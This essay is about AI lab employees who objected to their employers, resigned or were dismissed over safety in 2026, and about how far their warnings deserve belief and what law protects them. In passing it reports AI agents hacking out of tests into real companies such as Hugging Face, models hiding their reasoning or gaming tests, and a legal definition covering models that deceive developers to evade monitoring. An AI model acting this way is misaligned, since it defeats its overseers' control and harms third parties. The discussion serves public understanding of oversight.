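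Much of the objecting done inside a lab is routine. For example, a researcher writes up a test of a new model that her manager wants to launch on Thursday. If she softens a worrying result, she gives up her best chance to object, and if she exaggerates it, colleagues will discount her next warning.

The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* is more demanding. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. She must also refuse to complete plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. She need not resign from the firm, so the code allows a middle course that is often missing from arguments about AI labs.

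The engineers' rules don't fit AI well, because most AI researchers have no engineering licence to lose and there is no agreed standard for judging a plan for superintelligence. A researcher who refuses to work on a training run therefore has to rely more on her own judgement. She should refuse openly, because if she secretly slowed the run down, her managers would have good reason to distrust everything else she told them.

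She should also put serious objections in a dated memo, so that her superiors cannot say later that nobody warned them. Colleagues can help too, because a manager can dismiss one objector as a difficult employee more easily than two hundred. Those who organise a joint objection have a responsibility to the people they ask to sign it, particularly junior staff and anyone whose right to live in the country depends on the job.

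### Alex Turner at Google DeepMind

Turner, a safety researcher, tried most of this at Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026. He began in January, after federal officers shot and killed two people, by looking for a way to stop Google selling cloud services to the agencies involved. His campaign soon widened to the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use," with no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. DeepMind had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

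Turner's plan relied on the threat of resignations. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. Turner also got Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms and was fighting the government's retaliation in court.

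Turner did not want to build a large coalition of senior people who would threaten to resign together. He reasoned that the company could offer some of them retention bonuses, and that the rest would lose confidence once a few had accepted.

He also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal that Google could agree to. Its contract language would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, while still allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to tell all AI employees in a yearly report. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the draft.

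Turner and Dean had lunch in March, but Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him a verdict.

Google signed later that month. Turner learned of it at 11:45 one night from a group chat, because the company had not announced the deal internally. He had kept away from the press throughout the campaign. He had already considered leaving in February, and he left on 9 June without another job. He thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had refused the deal.

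A Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google also said it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments aren't binding, as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports.

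Both sides can cite the reported wording. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026) describes a contract that bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but denies Google any power to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Turner's reading seems better, because it is hard to see how Google would enforce the restriction if it can't veto a use.

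Turner concluded that staying at the company to influence its decisions does not work. He replies to colleagues who stay to steer it, "What steering?" If their influence could not secure one binding clause on an issue this clear, he doubts that it ever would. The argument is strong about Hassabis, who had both a role in those decisions and a public pledge, although Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

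Turner's own account also includes some evidence that objecting can work. Pentagon officials grew warier of Google partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. In 2018, employee protests had led it to drop a military contract and adopt principles against weapons work. Those prohibitions lasted until Google removed them in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) judged that employee power had waned since the protests.

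His campaign also didn't clearly test the threat of exit. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain some binding limits. But the contract could also lack them because Dean made the threat and Google called his bluff. Dean left in August, telling the New York Times that this would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

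More than 600 Google employees, about 0.3 percent of the workforce, had signed a separate letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Turner knows of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he felt "incredibly ashamed," but he was still working there when Turner published his account. Google could reasonably guess that most of the signatories would stay too.

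### Objecting together

Employees of several leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

They had a good reason to address the government instead of their own managers, since an employee who persuades one lab to slow down may only change which lab is ahead. Turner made the same point to NDTV when he asked how soon a company that saw no need to slow down would come along if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped.

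Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. Staff may have persuaded their chief executive, or he may already have agreed with them. His involvement made the petition a rather mild form of dissent, since OpenAI employees took little risk by signing a text that their own company had helped to write. They had not asked OpenAI to do anything alone, such as delay a model. The Google letter had far fewer signatures, but its signatories asked their employer to turn down a contract it wanted.

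By November some employees were complaining more specifically that their companies could not safely release certain models they had already built. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some were worried about reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to cheat on them. Others said advanced models were increasingly hiding their reasoning or giving explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them.

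Some of them thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson is plainly right about internal models, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

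IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios did not name the employees. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry exists in both companies, but not how many colleagues share it, and readers can't tell whether a given source ran the tests or only heard about them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. The employees may well have stayed anonymous to keep their jobs, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before.

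### The dismissal of three researchers at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had been doing much of what this view recommends. They were concerned about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A new design that let models reason without writing as much down might make them more capable, but would also make it harder to see what they were doing.

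*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes how the researchers objected. Balesni posted a link to an outside proposal against such designs in a staff channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak complained internally that METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack, would not get enough access. Wang signed a letter from AI employees calling for an international slowdown.

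On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article confused, but OpenAI began looking for a leak. Later that month its security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named the suspected leaker as Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the outside proposal and had helped METR with its investigation, and asked to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear.

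*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October in separate meetings that began at the same time. They say they received different explanations and never got a written account of what information they had mishandled. Korbak says his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni understood that OpenAI was accusing him of leaking, which he denies. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says she was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

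A week later they wrote to the company's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI answered on 9 October that it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied ever firing anyone, including these researchers, for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*) but has not said publicly what the misconduct was.

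Nobody outside OpenAI knows what information it thinks the three mishandled, or whether any of it reached The Information. All three deny sharing confidential material with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle, since deleted chats can't show whether the researchers shared confidential material. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

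It is also unproven that OpenAI was punishing them for their views. Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were held at the same time. The explanation Wang says she received does look odd, since an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Wang also says OpenAI had pushed people out in suspicious circumstances before. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed.

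However, a company might also hold simultaneous meetings at the end of a single leak investigation, to stop three suspects from warning one another. OpenAI says it agrees with the three that the industry needs a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning visible. Some of its critics have also kept their jobs. Joshua Achiam, who works there, publicly called the core of David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI "substantial and correct" in October, according to thezvi. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

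The dismissals could discourage objectors even if OpenAI's account is true. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. Employees know that three people who campaigned for safety lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but they don't know which contact OpenAI considered unacceptable. They may avoid even the conversations that OpenAI says it wants them to have. Korbak has asked AI companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, and OpenAI could do that without revealing anything about the investigation.

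## How far a leaver should be believed

Outsiders can check very little of what researchers say about life inside a lab, so they tend to judge the speaker instead. They have to decide whether the speaker is sincere, was in a position to know, and is right. Jensen Huang kept these questions separate when, according to Hindustan Times, he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. People can easily confuse these questions, for instance by taking the money Coxon gave up as evidence that AI is likely to kill everyone.

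### The shares Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation Nolan put at close to $2 trillion. Coxon's grant was therefore probably worth a lot, though nobody has published its size.

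Economists call a sacrifice like this a costly signal. Anyone can say they are frightened, so saying it proves little. An action is more persuasive if an insincere person would be unlikely to take it. If Coxon had wanted both attention and money, he could have waited until November, collected his shares and posted the same thread. He didn't wait, which is good evidence that money wasn't his motive.

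How strong a signal Coxon sent by giving up shares depends on how much he cared about them. He kept the ones he had earned at OpenAI, and The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports him as saying that the financial cost barely affected his decision. A sacrifice that a person hardly notices is a weaker signal than one that ruins him. The OpenAI shares also gave him some motive to damage Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but his statements don't fit that motive well, because he accused both companies and called Anthropic the more responsible company.

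Giving up money doesn't rule out other motives, such as fame or relief from what Coxon called a "feeling of impending doom." It also doesn't make a belief true. People have given away their savings because they sincerely expected the world to end on a particular date.

It would also be unfair to doubt everyone who made no such sacrifice, since a person can't forfeit shares that have already vested. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably had their shares already. Their departures are weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's.

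### Attacks on Coxon's motives

Some critics disputed that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, quotes the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who claimed to have evidence that Coxon spent less than two months at the company and cited a photograph of Coxon at a conference on 8 July. If Schachtel is right, the shares were more than four months from vesting rather than two, and Coxon misdescribed something he must have known. But a photograph is poor evidence of when someone started a job, and Schachtel had already changed his mind about this at least once.

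Townhall also reported that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds advocacy for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. Three well-known campaigners on AI risk reposted Coxon's thread within 15 minutes. The scholarship suggests that he had contact with people who feared AI before he worked in the field. It is much weaker evidence that he was acting for them, since he later spent three years making models more capable.

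The quick reposts are less mysterious than Townhall implied. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who amplified what he said. Yet when the television host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, Coxon answered, "Not at all." Taking advice is different from following someone else's plan, but his answer was too absolute, and he should have mentioned the advice. Sincere people also want an audience, so even a carefully planned announcement can be sincere.

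### Whether the warnings are advertising

Skeptics also suspect that talk of extinction helps the labs. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that they see the companies' own warnings as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt."

Richard Seymour makes a more careful version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." A machine that could kill everybody also sounds worth an enormous investment. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He objects to the effect of their words, and the lost shares don't rebut that objection. Ball's *We're all going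 to die, but not from AI* likewise blames the AI industry for imposing the extinction story on everyone else.

The charge fits Anthropic's usual argument better than it fits Coxon. When a company says that AI is dangerous and that a careful lab must therefore lead, its warning gives people a reason to back the company. Coxon rejected that reasoning and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which was unlikely to please investors who were paying for growth. Hubinger also told the public that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, an odd admission to make a few weeks before a possible share sale.

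Some evidence suggests that the alarm has hurt the labs. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it inadvisable for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. But Globes acknowledged that the company might have planned the delay anyway, and Nolan had already reported that the listing was slipping towards the following year.

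Some supporters of faster development suspect that fear of AI will produce rules that favour the biggest companies. A ban on improving models might protect whichever company was ahead when it began. That is a reason to examine such rules carefully, but a warning can benefit a company and still be true.

Landymore says resignation letters are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the writer or for a new venture. He didn't think Sharma fit the pattern, since a letter about AI safety was unlikely to help Sharma get into a poetry degree. According to The Next Web, Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, although he has since become famous. Benton fits the pattern better, since he called for independent assessment of the labs while moving to METR, which provides it. Readers can reasonably allow for that interest, which he disclosed, but he may also have chosen METR because he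 already believed in independent assessment.

### What different jobs let people see

A sincere person may still know little about the matter in dispute. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job." Even if Coxon was there for four months, as he says, it is fair to doubt how well he understood Anthropic's decisions. That doubt applies less to his understanding of the race between the companies, because he had spent three years at two of the competitors.

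Pretraining researchers are well placed to see how quickly models improve and how much their employer plans to spend on the next one, but they may see much less of testing and release decisions. Coxon's experience was broader than his job title suggests, according to The Free Press Journal, which says he was a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and co-wrote research on how neural networks work internally. It also says he had moved to safety research a week before he resigned, which is too short a time to have added much to his experience.

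Alignment researchers see how well the methods for controlling models work. Hubinger leads research on steering and controlling future AI systems, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, so few people could say with more authority that Anthropic lacks a plan for superintelligence.

David Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety reports, so he saw different things from Coxon. Someone in that job can learn which tests the company ran and how the results compare with what it told the public, and across 12 launches he could also see whether the same problems recurred. He was much better placed than Coxon to say whether a launch had been rushed. But he would not necessarily have known how fast the next generation of models was improving, which Coxon might have seen every week.

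None of them could observe how likely human extinction is. Their jobs gave them evidence that bears on it, such as how often models evade controls, but the likelihood also depends on what rival labs and governments will do and what future systems will be capable of. A listener can therefore believe Robinson about OpenAI's launches, and Hubinger about the missing plan, without taking either man's word for how great the danger is.

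### What Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed

Two of the three people who publicly backed Coxon that week still worked at Anthropic. The third, Benton, had left two weeks earlier, though news reports often group him with the others.

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply at length. He confirmed his colleagues' fear and the lack of a plan, but wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best," and he did not repeat Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly. He thought present models posed little risk and that the danger would come from recursive self-improvement. He made much the same point in a follow-up post citing Anthropic's own risk report, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that milder post.

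Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, confirmed that developers fear extinction and carry on because of commercial incentives and a race against less responsible rivals. His account was in one respect harsher than Coxon's account of Anthropic, which stressed the race and not the money. Marks said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior," and that many staff desperately wanted to slow down. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*, he also wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of tests and into real companies. Readers could check that last claim against the labs' own announcements. He did not call his employer irresponsible either.

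Benton came closest to endorsing the accusation, writing that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society. He also wrote that Hubinger, who had been his manager, meant what he said about extinction and had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before there was money in language models.

The support of Hubinger and Marks makes it very likely that Coxon was telling the truth about what his colleagues believe. Insiders are the best witnesses to that, and both men had something to lose by embarrassing their employer, although Dario Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hubinger and Marks gave much less support to Coxon's judgement that neither company was acting responsibly.

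### Hubinger's 10 percent

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade attracted the most attention, and some outlets reported it badly. Scripps News gave the figure as under 10 percent. The Next Web more carefully noted that it was a personal estimate, not a measurement or a forecast by Anthropic.

Nolan compares the figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is similar but covers only the next ten years. The survey questions weren't limited to that period, so he is a good deal more worried than the typical respondent was. Still, the survey shows that such fears existed well outside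 Anthropic.

People who work on related problems also give very different figures. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal. The gap between that and "more than 10 percent" suggests the numbers depend heavily on each person's judgement, although the two figures don't strictly contradict each other.

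Seymour disputes the theory behind all of them. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe its regular behaviour as a goal, but he thinks they are wrong to expect that "goal" to produce further ones, such as self-preservation. Even if he is right, OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. His objection is stronger against the prediction that future systems will acquire aims that lead them to eliminate people, since no incident so far has shown this. The vesting date of Coxon's shares does not help settle this disagreement.

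### How much a resignation should change an outsider's mind

A resignation is evidence that a lab is careless only if the resignation would be more likely at a careless lab than at a careful one. Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds that the lab is careless equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the resignation is at a careless lab than at a careful one.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 labs are careless and the rest are careful. An outsider who knows nothing else about a lab would give it a 30 percent chance of being careless. All the numbers here are invented.

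| What the outsider learns | Careless labs where this happens | Careful labs where this happens | Chance that the lab is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worried researcher resigns, which is equally likely at both kinds of lab | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| A worried researcher resigns, which is twice as likely at a careless lab | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| The researcher in the second row also says the lab skipped a safety test | 36 | 28 | 56% |
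| Records show that the lab did skip it | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Records show that the lab ran it | 6 | 21 | 22% |

In the top row, researchers are frightened of AI in general, and one in ten labs loses someone however it behaves. An outsider therefore learns nothing about the lab from a resignation. If carelessness instead doubles the resignation rate, a resignation raises the odds that the lab is careless from 3:7 to 6:7, a 46 percent chance.

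The allegation of a skipped test raises the chance somewhat even before anyone checks it, because a leaver is less likely to make it when nothing went wrong. Checking it changes the chance far more. If the records confirm it, the chance rises to 81 percent, and it would rise further if careful labs never skipped a test by mistake. If the lab can show that it ran the test, the chance falls to 22 percent, below the outsider's starting estimate. A vague complaint should persuade a sensible listener less because it can't be refuted, so the person making it doesn't risk helping the company.

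Coxon's resignation belongs near the top row as evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, so he knew the case for fearing AI long before he worked at a lab, and he said himself that he had seen no compromise on safety. But his former colleague Will DePue called him a "normal researcher," and friends hadn't expected him to leave on ethical grounds. Something changed his mind, and Axios reports that his breaking point was the pressure to win together with the growing difficulty of monitoring models. An outsider might reasonably become more worried about the industry without thinking any worse of Anthropic's care.

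Several resignations are stronger evidence than one, but they usually aren't fully independent. If ten independent departures each doubled the odds that a lab was careless, the probability would rise from 30 percent to 99.8 percent. Real departures should raise it less. Coxon and Benton were on the same British mathematical olympiad team as teenagers, Coxon's post prompted Benton to say more, and many of those leaving cite the same hacking incidents. A colleague who came to a similar doubt separately adds more evidence. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly whether things were moving too fast. Clark wasn't reacting to Coxon, though he presumably knew about the same incidents, and he said he wasn't sure.

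### The evidence from those who stay

If someone's departure counts as evidence of danger, the decisions of thousands of colleagues to stay should count as evidence against it, because they have seen much the same things.

But many who stay at a lab do so for reasons unrelated to safety. A researcher whose shares vest next spring may put off leaving, and may find it more comfortable to believe the work is fairly safe. Others stay because they fear the harm AI could do. Marks said he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely, and Benton described colleagues who felt trapped between handing the work to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Their decision to stay is evidence about how best to respond to the danger, but very little evidence that it is small.

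Staff opinion at a lab is skewed before anyone resigns, because people's views on AI affect where they choose to work. People who think it is wrong to build advanced AI mostly don't apply to a lab, so they tend to be underrepresented on its staff. But Anthropic has always attracted people who were already worried about AI, as Hubinger was, so a poll of its staff might overstate how alarming the evidence about AI looks to someone who arrives without an opinion.

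Marks remarked that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This may be because senior people know more, but they may also have joined when the company was small and hired mostly people who cared about safety. Comparing the same employees' opinions when they joined and several years later would help separate the two explanations, especially if the comparison included those who had left.

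### How people react to those who refuse

Psychologists have found that people judge whistleblowers and objectors partly according to their own values and position. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young asked 74 people to describe a time they had reported unethical behaviour, and another 61 to describe a time they had seen some and kept quiet. Those who had reported it used about ten times as many words related to fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used about twice as many related to loyalty. In other experiments, people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report a wrongdoer than people who had written about loyalty.

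These studies examined the decision to report rather than whether listeners believe the report, but they suggest why the same resignation can look admirable to one person and treacherous to another. They apply only partly to Coxon, because he had no wrongdoer to report and many of his colleagues at Anthropic would say that loyalty to the public and loyalty to the company's mission are the same thing.

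*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of resentment toward people who refuse on principle. In one, participants had to pick the likeliest suspect for a burglary from evidence that pointed to the only Black man in the group, and then learned that another participant had refused because the task was racist. They disliked the rebel, but people who had only watched did not. A further study traced the dislike to a belief that the rebel would look down on those who had gone along. In the last study, the dislike disappeared when participants had first written about a trait or value that was important to them.

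Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks showed him the opposite of resentment, at least in public. One might have expected them to resent him more than the public did, because a researcher who stays at a lab is in the position of someone who has completed the task. Perhaps his resignation was less of a reproach to them because both could describe their own work as an attempt to prevent the disaster. But two people are too few to generalize from, and colleagues who were angry with Coxon had good reason not to post about it.

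Another difference between the experiment and the labs is that the experiment's rebel was plainly right about the task, but people dispute whether Coxon was right about Anthropic. Colleagues who dislike a leaver may be defending themselves, and strangers who admire him had no stake in the work on the models, so both reactions are poor evidence of whether he is right.

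## What employees may disclose under their contracts and the law

An employee who resigns from an AI lab over safety usually can't show outsiders the test results and emails behind her opinion. She promised to keep her employer's information secret when she took the job, and that promise still binds her after she leaves. The law makes exceptions, but mostly for people who go to the authorities rather than the public. Outsiders therefore have to judge her character more closely than they would if they could see her evidence.

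### Duties that survive resignation

A researcher who resigns from a lab must still honour the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining, which typically covers anything non-public she learned at work. Trade secret law also binds her, even if she signed nothing. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The design of an unreleased model would qualify. A list of failed training experiments might too, since a rival could save a lot of money by not repeating them.

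The same Act gives her immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover telling a journalist.

A non-disparagement agreement bars the people who sign it from criticising the company. Companies often ask departing employees to sign one in return for severance pay. The agreement can cover true statements and opinions based entirely on public facts, so it can restrict even someone who has no confidential information to disclose.

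Without such an agreement, a former employee is generally free to give her opinion of the company. Jacob Coxon's sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly" reveals nothing about how either lab trains its models. If he had added the size of Anthropic's next training run, he would have been disclosing the company's confidential information, however good his reasons were.

Many remarks fall somewhere between the two. Jan Leike revealed a little about how OpenAI allocated computing power when he complained that his team was short of it. David Robinson also disclosed a fact from inside the company when he said he had never had a colleague with experience of running reactors, though that fact would be of little value to a competitor. A strictly worded confidentiality agreement might cover both remarks.

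Calling a statement an opinion doesn't always protect an employee from a defamation suit. "I think my manager lied about the test results" implies that the manager said something false, and the manager could sue if that isn't true.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI's paperwork let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign its exit agreement. Employers normally cannot take back vested equity. The agreement required signers to promise never to criticise the company and not to disclose that promise.

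Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, so his reason for leaving, much like Coxon's, was a prediction. He estimated that the equity he risked by refusing was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He pointed out that he was still not entirely free to talk, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

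Sam Altman apologised within a day or so of Piper's report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that granted these powers and carried Altman's signature, so he had either known or signed without reading closely. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

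The fact that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity is a weak defence, because the threat of cancellation could keep people quiet without being carried out. The episode also limits what anyone can infer from earlier silence, since someone who left OpenAI in 2023 and said nothing may have been content or may have been protecting equity that made up most of her wealth.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

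On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those protections concentrate on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

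1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
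4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the other processes had failed and then publish confidential information. The signatories limited it by saying that people should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use that first.

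OpenAI has met much of the first principle. It removed non-disparagement terms from its standard departure paperwork, and in October 2024 it published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, with a promise not to retaliate. Anthropic admitted in the summer of 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns, and that autumn it added a similar commitment to its safety framework.

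OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR (2026), the evaluator that Joe Benton joined. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the competent authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. No lab is known to have accepted the fourth principle. Staff can lose their jobs when they and management read the rules differently. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over dealings with outsiders that the researchers say were proper.

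### California's SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's law matters most to their staff. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the state's frontier AI law in full. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets employees report either a danger or a violation of the law, with different rules for each.

Only a "covered employee" can rely on the danger rule. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The section lists four kinds of incident:

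- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

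SB 53's definition of a protected employee plainly covers a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the definition might also cover anyone working on information security, since they guard the model weights, but that a narrow reading could cover only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. Coxon's old job in pretraining probably falls outside the definition, because he was making models more capable rather than managing their risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as quite narrow.

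A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, and that a catastrophic risk is the source of it. She can be mistaken and still have protection, as long as her evidence gave her reasonable grounds. The statute doesn't define "specific and substantial," but it defines catastrophic risk at length. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

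- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law requires a definite danger, but an employee may report it before anyone has died or a model has escaped, while there is still time to prevent the harm. But the definition leaves out some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it doesn't cover a risk of 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths that a model causes in separate incidents, or a cyberattack of any size that a human directs.

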